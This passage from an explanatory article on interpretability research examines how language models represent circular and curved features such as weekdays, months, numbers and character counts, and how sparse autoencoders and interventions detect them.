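These are good results. If the scores were unrelated to what makes the calendar clusters interesting, the chance that all three would rank in the top 28 of 1,000 would be about 1 in 50,000. Going through the plots in order of the product score would have turned up all three circles within 28 plots, while the researchers had looked at about 500.

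The months are less secure than the other two, though, and someone who stopped after the first 100 plots in the alternative list would have missed them. The researchers describe the product as one of many possible ways to turn two numbers into a ranking. They had also picked out the three clusters by eye before checking their ranks, so the ranks show that the tests agree with that earlier judgement.

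It is also unclear whether the clusters score well because of their circles. The weekday circle lies in the plane of the second and third components, which is one of the four planes in the average. Engels and colleagues show that this plane has a lower mixture index and a higher separability index than is typical, but the other planes count just as much towards the rank. The days probably still form separate clumps in those planes, which is enough for a good score. The ranking of the weekday and month clusters also fits this explanation, since the product in the table above is 1.39 for exact weekdays and 1.19 for exact months. Real reconstructions are much messier than exact corners, so this may be a coincidence.

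Eight clusters ranked above the weekdays. The leading group includes one cluster for the word "such" and one for the letter "B". When the researchers coloured the points by the next token in the text, these two clusters showed some grouping that the current token did not explain. They looked for this because earlier work suggested that very small transformers represent what the text so far implies about what comes next. They describe the grouping only as possible support for that idea. It is unclear whether the uninterpreted high-scoring clusters are real multidimensional features that nobody recognises or just clumpy clouds of points.

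No cutoff on the indices separates irreducible features from reducible ones. On one artificial shape, Engels and colleagues read a mixture index of 0.26 as a sign of a probable mixture, yet an exact heptagon has a higher index, 0.29. The indices are useful for deciding which plots to look at first, but they can't establish whether a cluster is a single feature.

### A superposition hypothesis with room for planes

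If some features need several dimensions, the usual account of superposition needs a small repair. In place of the older sum of single directions, Engels and colleagues propose

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each fᵢ may now be a short list of numbers, such as the cosine and sine of the weekday's angle, and the matrix Vᵢ places that list in a plane or another small subspace of the activation space. Any direction in one feature's subspace has to be nearly perpendicular to any direction in another's. Every feature must be irreducible, and the features must be independent of one another on the inputs where they are active together.

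The researchers correctly call the multidimensional hypothesis stricter than the older one, even though it allows more kinds of feature. Choosing two perpendicular axes in each plane and treating the two coordinates as separate features turns a sum of planes into a sum of lines. The result satisfies the older hypothesis, which sets no condition on how features depend on one another. Converting in the other direction requires combining dependent features into one.

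The circles overturned only part of the earlier picture. Activations can still be written as a sum of one-dimensional terms, with the weekday circle as a cosine feature plus a sine feature. But we can no longer assume that each term means something on its own, since nobody interpreting the model would think of the sine of the weekday as a concept. This changes very little for people who cared mainly about the formula, but it is a bigger problem for people who expected to interpret a model one direction at a time.

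The independence condition looks too strong to be true as written. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December than July, so the features for holidays and months are dependent when both are active, and under the hypothesis they would have to be parts of one larger feature. Almost everything in language is correlated with something else, so applying the condition strictly could merge features until few low-dimensional ones remained. Engels and colleagues regard their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether the hypothesis is the best description of what models do. Neither version of the hypothesis determines where features lie relative to one another, a gap that Jake Mendel pointed out in 2024.

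Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces, like that of single directions, can still grow exponentially with the dimension d of the space. Their construction starts with nearly perpendicular vectors and groups them. If any two vectors have a dot product of at most δ, two planes built from pairs of them can overlap by up to about 2δ, because the small overlaps add up. Keeping the overlap between planes to δ therefore requires starting with vectors whose dot products are at most about δ/2. The number of available vectors depends exponentially on d·δ², so halving δ divides the exponent by four. For features with k dimensions, the construction divides the exponent by about k².

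This is only a guaranteed minimum. The researchers also prove a maximum, which is far larger, and the true value could be anywhere between them. If it is close to the minimum, each extra dimension greatly reduces the number of features a model can fit, which creates a strong incentive to use as few dimensions as possible for each feature. The calculation also assumes that all features have the largest allowed dimension. A model with a few circular features among many thousands of one-dimensional ones would lose much less capacity.

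### Is a circle linear?

Engels and colleagues first published their paper as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The title started an argument about what "linear" means, and the most influential reply came from Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he conceded that the definition in *Toy Models* had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, whatever their dimension.

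Olah describes mathematical linearity through two properties. The first, composition as addition, means that the model represents two features present together by the sum of their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, means that a longer vector makes a feature stronger without changing its meaning.

A circular feature can have both properties, but the scaling property restricts its shape. Each point on the circle has to lie on a ray from the origin, and moving along the ray can change only the intensity, so "Tuesday" becomes fainter or stronger but remains Tuesday. The rays meet at a single point at zero intensity, though a constant offset may move that point away from the origin. Only a change of angle can change the meaning. GPT-2's weekday cluster forms a cone that looks a lot like this. The search was not designed to test Olah's condition, so the resemblance is a modest point in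 favour of calling the feature linear.

He considered adding a third requirement, that a weighted sum can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was not sure it belonged in the definition. This requirement is close to what Garg and colleagues later called linear accessibility.

Olah considers mathematical linearity the much deeper of the two original claims, for practical reasons. If some features are multidimensional, most methods for studying models can adapt with little change, and the work might even get easier. But if representations do not add and scale, researchers are "back to the drawing board" and have to reopen basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights.

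He also argues that most of the older evidence still holds if features are multidimensional. A probe for Tuesday detects one fixed meaning, which on a circle corresponds to one ray, and a ray is a direction. Adding a vector to push a model towards Tuesday also works along that ray. The success of probes and added vectors therefore supports mathematical linearity.

That seems correct, but "little change" probably understates the consequences for research with sparse autoencoders. Olah himself observes that no ray on such a feature is privileged, so treating rays as features would give infinitely many of them. An autoencoder can learn only a few, and in the artificial experiments on circles, any rotation of those it learned would have worked equally well. The common practice of labelling latents one at a time depends on features being one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues raise this concern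 in their discussion, where they question whether individual latents are the right units for explaining what a model computes.

Olah cautions that plots of manifolds can mislead. Neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel by definition, but a model may need to distinguish them sharply. If the days of the week form a flat heptagon, for example, a weighted sum meant to detect Tuesday still gives Monday 62% of Tuesday's value. A model could reduce this confusion by bending the ring into further dimensions, which would move the days further apart. Someone who finds a clean circle in two principal components might then dismiss the remaining components as noise, even though the model needs them to separate the days.

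A revision of the circles paper kept the old title but accepted the distinction in a footnote: the features are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. By early 2025 the paper had been retitled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which is less striking but considerably more accurate. Both sides now agree that the weekday circles are evidence against one-dimensionality but not against addition and scaling.

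### Networks that store by scale

For an example of mathematical linearity failing, we have to look at much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and stores all its memory in a single vector, the state. The researchers varied the size of the state from 48 to 1,024 numbers. All the networks learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of test sequences without a mistake.

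The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace of the state. They tested this by learning a rotation of the state and assigning each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the values in some positions' dimensions with those from a run on another sequence, and checked whether the network's output changed at exactly those positions. This worked every time with a 1,024-dimensional state, 91% of the time with 512 dimensions, and never with 48 or 64. The hypothesis that subspaces store pairs of neighbouring symbols fit the middle sizes better, with 97% success at 256, but it also failed for the smallest networks.

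Csordás and colleagues found the explanation in the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the network's state. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each later symbol entered at a smaller scale. The network uses the same directions for every position, and the scale of a symbol's vector indicates its position in the sequence. The researchers call these onion representations because the layers have to be peeled off one at a time.

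Decimal digits work similarly. The number 0.73 stores a 7 and a 3, and anyone can recover both, but multiplying 0.73 by a constant does not isolate the 3.

The test of this idea was to subtract one symbol's vector at the scale of its position and add another symbol's vector at the same scale. This changed the output as intended in 83% of cases for the smallest networks and 87% for the next size up, so the state is still roughly a sum of vectors. But shortening a symbol's vector moves the symbol to another position instead of making it fainter, so the vector's scale does not represent intensity.

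This is limited evidence about language models, because the networks were small, the task was artificial, and the larger networks did develop separate subspaces. The onion edit also worked on those larger networks about 95% of the time, so its success alone does not show that a network uses scale in place of direction. The case is stronger for the smallest networks, where the subspace test failed completely. The researchers checked that the test could succeed on small networks by running it on a variant of the task. Unlike the weekday circles, the result is therefore a counterexample to the claim that networks only ever learn linear representations.

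### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

Settling the question of linearity does not explain what makes a ring of days one feature rather than a set of one-dimensional features that appear together. In the Anthropic note, Olah suggests that one can probably always describe a multidimensional feature as such a set, but he proposes continuity as a reason to prefer describing it as one feature. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the days also has meaning, which one would not expect from seven separate features.

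In the plots from the search, the days lay at the corners of a heptagon, with little between them except Mistral's "weekend" tokens. Engels and colleagues note that their definition does not require a feature to be continuous, but that a continuous one would have a lower mixture index and look more like a representation of time. The reference values above are consistent with the claim about the index, which drops from 0.29 for seven corners to 0.22 for a full circle.

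They tested continuity in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day of the week. They plotted the activation vectors from layer 30 of 32 in the plane that best displays the seven plain weekdays. The "very early" version of each day lay towards the day before, and the "very late" version lay towards the day after. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

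This comes close to the test Olah had in mind, and the result is what would be expected from a continuous feature. If the model stored the days as seven unrelated labels, "very late on Monday" would not be expected to move towards Tuesday in particular. But the evidence is two plots of 14 phrases each, and the researchers report no measure of how regular the shifts were. The test also used layer 30, close to the output, while the cluster search had found Mistral's circle at layer 8.

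The plots could also be explained by the model representing "very late on Monday" as mostly Monday and a little Tuesday, using two separate features that are both partly active. Their sum would also lie between the two days, but on the straight line between two corners of the heptagon rather than on the arc, where a value of a circular feature would fall. The middle of that line is at 90% of the circle's radius, so telling the two explanations apart would require precise measurements, and intensity already changes the radius by more than this 10% difference.

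## Intervention experiments: whether models compute with the circles

Plotting the days in a circle doesn't show whether a model uses that arrangement, so Engels and colleagues tested this directly. They asked models questions about dates, moved the starting day to another point on its circle while the model was running, and measured how the answer changed. The results show that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can read the day or month from its position on the circle, but not that they reach the answer by rotating the circle. Later work on a newer Llama model suggests that it uses ordinary addition instead.

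### Two calendar tasks

The prompts end with phrases such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The Weekdays task combines seven starting days with durations of one to seven days, which makes 49 prompts. The Months task combines twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months, which makes 144. An answer counts as correct if the model scores the right day or month above all the others.

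| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic. A calendar circle is therefore no evidence that a model can do this arithmetic, and it may simply reflect which words occur together in text.

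The two larger models do much better, but they make different mistakes. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 are one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months are one month too early. Someone who counted the starting day as day one would make the same mistake. Llama seems to default to certain words when it gets weekdays wrong, since 18 of its 20 wrong answers are "Tuesday" or "Thursday".

The weekday scores also vary between experiments. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same 49 prompts and reports 59% for Mistral, close to the table's 63%, but 86% for Llama, compared with the table's 59%. The two larger models in the table fail at plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so they do not seem to be applying a general procedure for modular arithmetic to the calendar.

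### Moving the starting day

The intervention changes the activation vector at the token for the starting day. The researchers collect this vector at one layer for all 49 weekday prompts and use PCA to reduce the 49 vectors to five dimensions. They then fit a circular probe, a linear map P that sends each reduced vector as close as possible to circle(a), the cosine and sine of the angle for the prompt's starting day a.

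To change Monday into Thursday, they replace the activation vector with

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ·P⁺·(circle(Thursday) − P·W·x̄)

Here x̄ is the average vector over all prompts, W is the matrix that reduces a vector to five dimensions, and P⁺ (the pseudoinverse of P) turns a point in the plane back into a five-dimensional vector. The new vector has Thursday's position on the circle and is otherwise average.

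This is a stricter test than ordinary activation patching, which copies everything in a vector from a run on another prompt. Here the researchers use only the label "Thursday", so the inserted days differ from one another in only two numbers. They average out the rest of the vector because a model may store the day in several places, and information about Monday left elsewhere in the vector could interfere with the inserted Thursday.

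They measure the effect using logits, the scores that a model assigns to candidate tokens and then converts into probabilities. If they change Monday to Thursday in "Two days from Monday is", they subtract the logit of Saturday, the new answer, from the logit of Wednesday, the original one. A negative difference means that the new answer is more likely than the original. At −2, for example, it is e², or about seven, times as likely as the original.

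Replacing the starting day in each weekday prompt with each of the six other days gives 294 patches. Replacing the starting month in each month prompt with each of the eleven other months gives 1,584.

For comparison, the researchers copied the whole vector from a run with the other day, which gives a practical upper bound. They also tried copying only the five leading principal components and leaving the rest of the original vector in place. Finally, they replaced the whole vector with the average, which deletes the day. In early layers, this last baseline should give a difference of about zero, because the model no longer has any information about the original day, so every swap from Monday to Thursday cancels out one from Thursday to Monday.

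In the early layers of both models, moving the day around the circle had almost the same effect as copying the whole vector. The effect of changing the original token faded at around layers 15 to 17, because by then attention heads, which move information between tokens, had copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

The circular intervention also usually beat copying the five principal components, but this comparison favours the circular intervention because it removes any trace of the original day from the other dimensions, while copying five components leaves it there. The comparison with copying the whole vector is more informative, because that also removes any trace of the original day at that token.

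Engels and colleagues summed up the result for a conference as "Yes, the circle is causal!" This is correct in the sense that the model can identify the day from a position in the plane alone. But the seven points could also act as seven separate labels, and the average logit difference does not measure how often the model's top answer changed as intended.

### Positions off the circle

Engels and colleagues then tested positions that don't correspond to any day. At layer 5 of Mistral, they placed the starting day at 100 angles and at distances from the center ranging from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which answer received the highest logit. From this map, they conclude that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

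This fits Olah's condition that moving along a ray should change a feature's intensity but not its meaning. It does not show whether the model uses the angle as a continuous quantity or only to select one of seven days, because the highest logit jumps from one day to another in either case. Seven separate detectors, each taking a weighted sum of the two coordinates, would also divide the plane into wedges.

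In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found evidence for the selector. They measured how much a small change to the vector at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B affects the vector at layer 28. Changes near one of the seven days had little effect, while changes between days had much more. The insensitive regions extended outward from the ring like spokes. They also found that the model makes little use of the space between the spokes. Mentioning a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

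This weakens the argument from continuity for treating the days as one feature, although they still lie in calendar order around a plane.

### Probes trained with labels and the plane from clustering

None of these interventions used the sparse autoencoder. The researchers found the plane by fitting a probe to prompts with known starting days, and such a probe can partly create the circle it is supposed to find.

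A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how well a linear map could reproduce a calendar circle even if the model's vectors were not arranged in one. Once centred, the average vectors for the seven days span at most six dimensions. If they lie there in no particular arrangement and all five principal components describe the day, a linear map from those five dimensions would reproduce, on average, 5/6 (83%) of the variance of an ideal circle. For twelve months, the share is 5/11 (45%). A map from a plane chosen without regard to the calendar would reproduce only 2/6 (33%) for days and 2/11 (18%) for months.

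A good fit for the weekday probe would therefore, on its own, be weak evidence of a circle. But Engels and colleagues also saw circles in the first two principal components at many layers, and PCA does not use the labels.

They addressed the gap between the two methods by intervening in the plane that the cluster search had found at layer 8 of Mistral, which is spanned by the second and third principal components of the weekday cluster's reconstructions. When they projected the activation vectors from the Weekdays prompts onto this plane, the days formed a circle. They still needed labels to fit a probe within the plane that determines which angle stands for which day, but the labels did not affect the choice of plane.

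| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Average logit difference at layer 8 | At layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular probe, from five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Probe in the plane from clustering | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the plane found by clustering gives 78% of the effect of the label-trained probe. Intervening on it makes the new answer about 7 times as likely as the original, compared with 13 times for the probe. This is the most direct evidence that the circle found by clustering and the circle in the arithmetic task are the same feature, or at least overlap heavily.

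More surprisingly, the label-trained probe has almost no effect two layers earlier, at layer 6, while the plane from clustering still works. Nearby layers usually have similar representations, so a probe that had found the model's own weekday plane should work at both layers. We would expect a value near zero if the intervention deleted the day without inserting another.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. A simpler explanation is that the circular probe was fitted to 49 nearly identical sentences at a single layer, while the autoencoder was trained on more than a billion tokens of varied text. The comparison covers one task in one model, so it would be risky to conclude that planes from autoencoders are generally more robust.

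### A circle for the answer

The model predicts the answer to a calendar question at the last token. To see how the answer gets there, Engels and colleagues copied the outputs of individual components between 40 pairs of prompts. The components that mattered were a few attention heads, which copy the day and the duration to the last token, and the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), blocks of neurons that process each token's vector separately. The MLPs at the last token appear to compute the answer at around layers 20 to 25.

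The leading principal components at that token show no circle for the answer, because the vectors also contain the starting day and the duration. The researchers removed this interference using a method that they call explanation via regression. One chooses some functions of the prompt, uses linear regression to predict the activation vectors from them, and examines what is left. For the Weekdays task, they used seven yes-or-no functions for the starting day and seven for the duration. This amounts to writing

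x = (a vector for the starting day) + (a vector for the duration) + remainder

This subtraction leaves the answer circle unchanged. For a starting day a and duration b, the circle's coordinates are the cosine and sine of 2π(a + b)/7. Both average to zero over the seven durations for every starting day, and over the seven starting days for every duration, so no sum of a day vector and a duration vector can explain any part of the circle.

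At layer 25 of Mistral, the seven answers formed a clear circle in the two leading components of the remainder. The researchers repeated the regression across layers 17 to 29, adding functions until they had explained most of the variance. The answer circle explained more of the variance in later layers. One of the added functions applied only to a duration of one day, which may mean that Mistral handles "tomorrow" separately.

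The researchers suggest that the late MLPs may use a trigonometric algorithm. One candidate is the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks, which rotates one point on the circle by the angle of the other. Another is the related "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points and then doubles the angle of the result.

The answer circle is consistent with both but is weak evidence for either. Regression shows what the vectors contain, but it doesn't show how later layers use that information. By layer 25 the model also has to favour one day name over six similar ones, and the vectors that do this could form a circle however the model worked out the answer. The crucial step, combining the day and the duration, remained unexplained.

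### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) looked for the clock algorithm in how models do ordinary addition. Three models were tested on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found the curve with a Fourier transform, which splits a changing quantity into waves, rather than with a sparse autoencoder. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and used the transform to see which parts of the activation vectors repeat as the number increases. The strongest short periods were 2, 5 and 10. The vectors for 0 to 99 also had a component that increased roughly linearly.

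The researchers combined these patterns, together with a period of 100, into what they call a generalized helix. It places a number a at a fixed linear combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This gives one line and four circles, or nine functions. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so a number's position represents its last digit. The "circle" with period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, so it fits on a line.

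Several periods are useful because a single circle separates neighboring numbers poorly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains this for small networks that do modular addition. If the answer is 13, then 12 and 14 also score highly on one circle.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the vector at that number's token with the one the helix predicts for the right number. They measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they also tried replacing it with the full original vector for the right number, that vector's leading principal components, and a polynomial fit with as many terms as the helix. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J.

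| Task | Full vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full vector's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no such effect, so having nine adjustable terms does not by itself explain the result. The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, which suggests that the models represent something about numbers that the helix does not capture.

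The researchers then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10 fall on the same points of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the line and the circle with period 100 can distinguish them.

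However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that produces the new helix. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identity for cos(a + b), but their evidence covers only the inputs and outputs of those layers. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which may use other methods as well.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes an opposing view that models reach correct answers through a "bag of heuristics". On that view, periodic patterns could come from many separate rules rather than from one rotation.

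### Months as ordinary numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these tools to revisit calendar arithmetic. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what month is six months after August. For durations of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions and 92% of the weekday questions correctly. Most errors occurred where the answer wraps around to the start of the cycle.

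The researchers trained a search procedure to find small subspaces that each contain a single variable, such as the starting month. They tested a subspace by copying its contents from one prompt to another and checking whether the answer changed as if only that variable had changed. Just before the layer 18 MLP, at the last token, they could swap the starting month or the duration this way with over 95% accuracy. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but swapping the answer worked almost every time. This shows that the model combines the starting month and the duration in that MLP.

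If the model combined them by turning the calendar circle, the circle should be present at the last token around layer 18. Circular probes did not reliably detect a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, though they detected one for the starting month or day at its own token throughout the model.

At layer 18, the model instead appears to do ordinary addition. August is month 8, so "six months after August" becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activations between month questions and plain addition problems. When they copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". The copying worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention.

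In the other direction, activations copied from a month question into an addition problem made the model give the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. Activations from two questions with the same answer, "September", could produce different sums, 9 and 21. A circle of months could not represent this difference, because 9 and 21 are the same point on it.

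The model does use circles to compute the sum, but their periods are those of the decimal system, such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on plain addition and used them to steer the answers to calendar questions. They also identified 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, which perform the addition in all the tasks and form separate groups for different periods. The steering had to be ten times as strong as the model's own signal, so these circles alone may not determine the answer.

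This does not contradict the interventions on Mistral and Llama 3 8B, which changed the starting day at its own token in early layers. A model could read the day from the circle, convert it to a number, add the duration, and convert the sum back. The calendar circle would then represent the input and the output, but the addition would happen elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, though, and Mistral may combine the day and the duration differently.

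### Counting characters in a line

Better evidence that a language model computes with the shape of a curve comes from line breaking, a task unrelated to calendars. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

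The researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers. They found ten latents that each respond to a different range of the character count, such as 35 to 55. About two are active at any count, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

They then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between these averages. In those six dimensions, the averages traced a twisting curve. Reconstructions from the ten latents alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

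A linear probe alone would not have revealed the curve. It predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, so a single weighted sum explains nearly all of the variation in the count.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve with two interventions. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. They also took a prompt whose current line had 42 characters and replaced this count with others, by subtracting the average vector for 42 and adding the average vector for the new count. Making this change only in the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

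The researchers could also see how the model uses the character-count curve. The line-break token carries a similar curve for line width. An attention head copies from earlier tokens according to how well vectors match after passing through its weights. In certain heads that the researchers call boundary heads, the weights twist one curve relative to the other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is almost full, and the head then attends to the line-break token.

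This would not work if the count and the width each lay along a single direction. The comparison would then amount to multiplying them, and the product keeps growing as either increases instead of peaking where they nearly match. The turning is visible in the weights here, but nobody has shown weights turning the weekday circle by the duration in the calendar tasks.

The same output from one boundary head could mean that 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Together they place the number of remaining characters on a curve in two dimensions. In the model's late layers, this number and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

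The researchers started with the line-breaking task and looked at which latents from an unsupervised dictionary contributed to the model's prediction. To find the rest of the family, they measured how each latent's activity varied with the character count, which they could calculate from the text. They drew the curve using averages for known counts, rather than finding it by clustering decoder directions.

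The latents were still important, because Gurnee and colleagues had made little progress when they first tried to understand the task using only probes and interventions. They did not know to separate the current character count from the line width, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks.

The role of these latents was hard to recognise. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on text they had wrapped to known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports a similar problem in openly available models, where sparse autoencoder latents also respond to particular ranges of positions, but automatically generated descriptions often leave out their role in counting.

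## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoders on curved features

Researchers can test how a sparse autoencoder represents a curved feature by training it on data generated from known shapes. In these tests, autoencoders often use more latents to represent a shape than the shape has dimensions. One comparison also suggests that similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues used to find the calendar circles, is a poor guide to which latents represent the same shape.

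### Common manifolds and rare features

When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents. They worried that a large dictionary might therefore use latents to divide a common circle into ever finer pieces, leaving fewer for rarer features.

They studied the problem with a model that Ari Brill had developed to explain how neural networks improve with size. Suppose that feature i occurs in a share pᵢ of activation vectors, that nᵢ latents represent it, and that Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss each time it occurs. The total expected loss is then

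p₁·L₁(n₁) + p₂·L₂(n₂) + p₃·L₃(n₃) + …

and the best autoencoder divides its N latents among the features so that this sum is as small as possible. The formula assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Real features violate both assumptions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

For a yes-or-no feature of strength 1, the loss is 1 if no latent represents it and λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty, if one does. A second latent doesn't reduce the loss further, so if all features are of this kind, an autoencoder with N latents learns the N most frequent ones. On a manifold, extra latents can keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues model this decline as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents representing the manifold and a smaller β means the loss falls more slowly as latents are added. They also assume that the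 frequency of the feature with rank i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a larger α makes the rare features rarer.

At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing. If every feature is a manifold with the same β, then pᵢ·nᵢ^(−(1+β)) has to be equal for all of them, which gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If α is smaller than β, the number of features that have at least one latent grows in proportion to N, and the manifolds do little harm. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found, D(N), grows more slowly:

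D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, when α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most frequent feature was a manifold and the rest were yes-or-no features. With α at 0.5 and β far below it, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents all tiled the same manifold.

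### Evidence from real dictionaries

Whether this happens in practice depends on α and β, which are both hard to measure. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on spheres of different dimensions. When all the points lay exactly on the surface, the loss for higher-dimensional spheres could keep falling until the autoencoder had at least 10,000 latents. For spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which is low enough to cause problems.

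When the distance from the centre varied, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Latents can only add positive amounts, so the autoencoder was probably using one latent for each end of each axis. A circle would then take about four latents, however large the dictionary. An autoencoder with a different activation rule behaved the same way. GPT-2's weekday cone also varies in distance from its centre. Michaud and colleagues consider the levelling off in loss the strongest argument against their own worry, but they are unsure what would happen if a manifold also rippled through many extra dimensions.

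They estimated α from Gemma Scope, a published collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents in two of these autoencoders by how often each was active, and found that frequency fell as rank to the power of −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They take this to imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. However, the power in their formula is −(1+α), so these exponents give an α between −0.43 and −0.26. That is smaller than any positive β, which would put the autoencoders in the harmless regime. In any case, latent frequencies are a rough guide to feature frequencies, particularly if several latents tile one feature.

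Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs of heavy tiling. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, most of them would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were closer than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one the researchers examined, with about 262,000 latents, all of these neighbours were dead. The active latents in these pairs often responded to single digits or letters, which nobody has explained.

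In the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 latents had a very close neighbour. These could be duplicates, though, because a penalty on the sum of the activations does little to prevent two latents from representing the same feature.

The researchers leave the question open. Their measurements on language models make tiling by thousands of latents unlikely but would not detect tiling on a smaller scale. On a flat circle around the origin, neighbouring latents reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them, so a dozen latents arranged around the months would have gone unnoticed.

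### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues, many of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, ask which arrangement of latents would be most useful to someone studying the model. Michaud and colleagues counted latents but did not address this question. Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds, much like the sum of planes that Engels and colleagues proposed, and distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent one of these manifolds.

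In capture, a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold. The number of latents is at most the dimension of the flat space containing the manifold, which is two for a circle. The same latents are active for every value, and only their strengths change. For the days of the week, two latents would together give each day's position on the circle, and neither would be meaningful alone.

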